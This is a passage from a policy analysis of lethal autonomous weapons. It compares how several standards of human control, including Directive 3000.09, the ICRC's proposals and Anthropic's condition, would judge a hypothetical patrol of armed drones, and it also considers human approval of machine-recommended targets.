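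Supporters of a treaty reply that the law of war places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, which may leave a gap in accountability. In den Bosch described this argument in March, according to ThePrint. Austria adds that many separate national interpretations would undermine the law. These are good reasons for common rules, but a rule as loose as "context-appropriate" would leave much of the same room for interpretation. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could be more precise, but it would probably not include Russia or the United States. South Korea and South Africa warned against splitting the work between forums, and South Korea wants all the major states in the process.

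### Layered control under each standard

The patrol of four armed drones is a useful test case. It has permission to attack armoured vehicles on ten kilometres of road until an hour after its last contact with headquarters. The table describes drones that work as their makers promise.

| Standard | Where it places people | Whether the patrol would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | At the setting of bounds, with commanders responsible | Yes, if the bounds match the commander's intentions and the drones pass their reviews |
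| Monitoring, as the April 2026 doctrine foresees | On the loop | While the link works |
| The Senate committee's text | On the loop, with a means to intervene | While the link works; doubtful during the hour without contact |
| Anthropic's condition | At each use of force | No |
| Roff and Moyes's version of meaningful human control | At each attack | No, if the drones go from one attack to the next without a new order |
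| Cook's test | At the setting of bounds | Probably, given the short time, the small area and the distinctive targets |
| The ICRC's proposals | At the setting of bounds, with limits on the kind of target | Probably, since armoured vehicles are military by nature |
| The UN elements | Wherever direct or indirect control ensures compliance with the law | Yes, on Türkiye's interpretation |

Small changes to the patrol would alter these results. If the commander added armed men on foot to the target list, the drones would break the ICRC's ban but could still comply with the directive. If the commander removed the one-hour expiry, the directive would still let the drones attack until 18:00, but Cook's test and the ICRC's concern with predictability would both count against them. If the rules required constant supervision, the drones would be grounded whenever an enemy jammed the link, and the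 army might then fire artillery shells, which nobody can recall either.

Layered control also depends on conditions that these standards hardly mention. The directive limits how long a weapon may act but does not require reports to reach headquarters in time for someone to judge them and send new orders. The Senate text calls for adequate monitoring data, which could cover timely reporting if the Pentagon defined "adequate" by the time available to act. The standards also mostly apply to one system at a time, so they could miss harm that several patrols cause together even when each one complies.

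Software that recommends targets can most easily meet the strictest requirements for human control. An officer who approves each name on a machine's list in twenty seconds makes the final decision to use force, as Anthropic's condition requires, and is in the loop, as the Pentagon promises. Roff and Moyes would object because they require the officer to understand the attack. The drone commander, who spent a morning choosing the road, the hours and the targets, gave the attack far more thought but would not meet Anthropic's condition.
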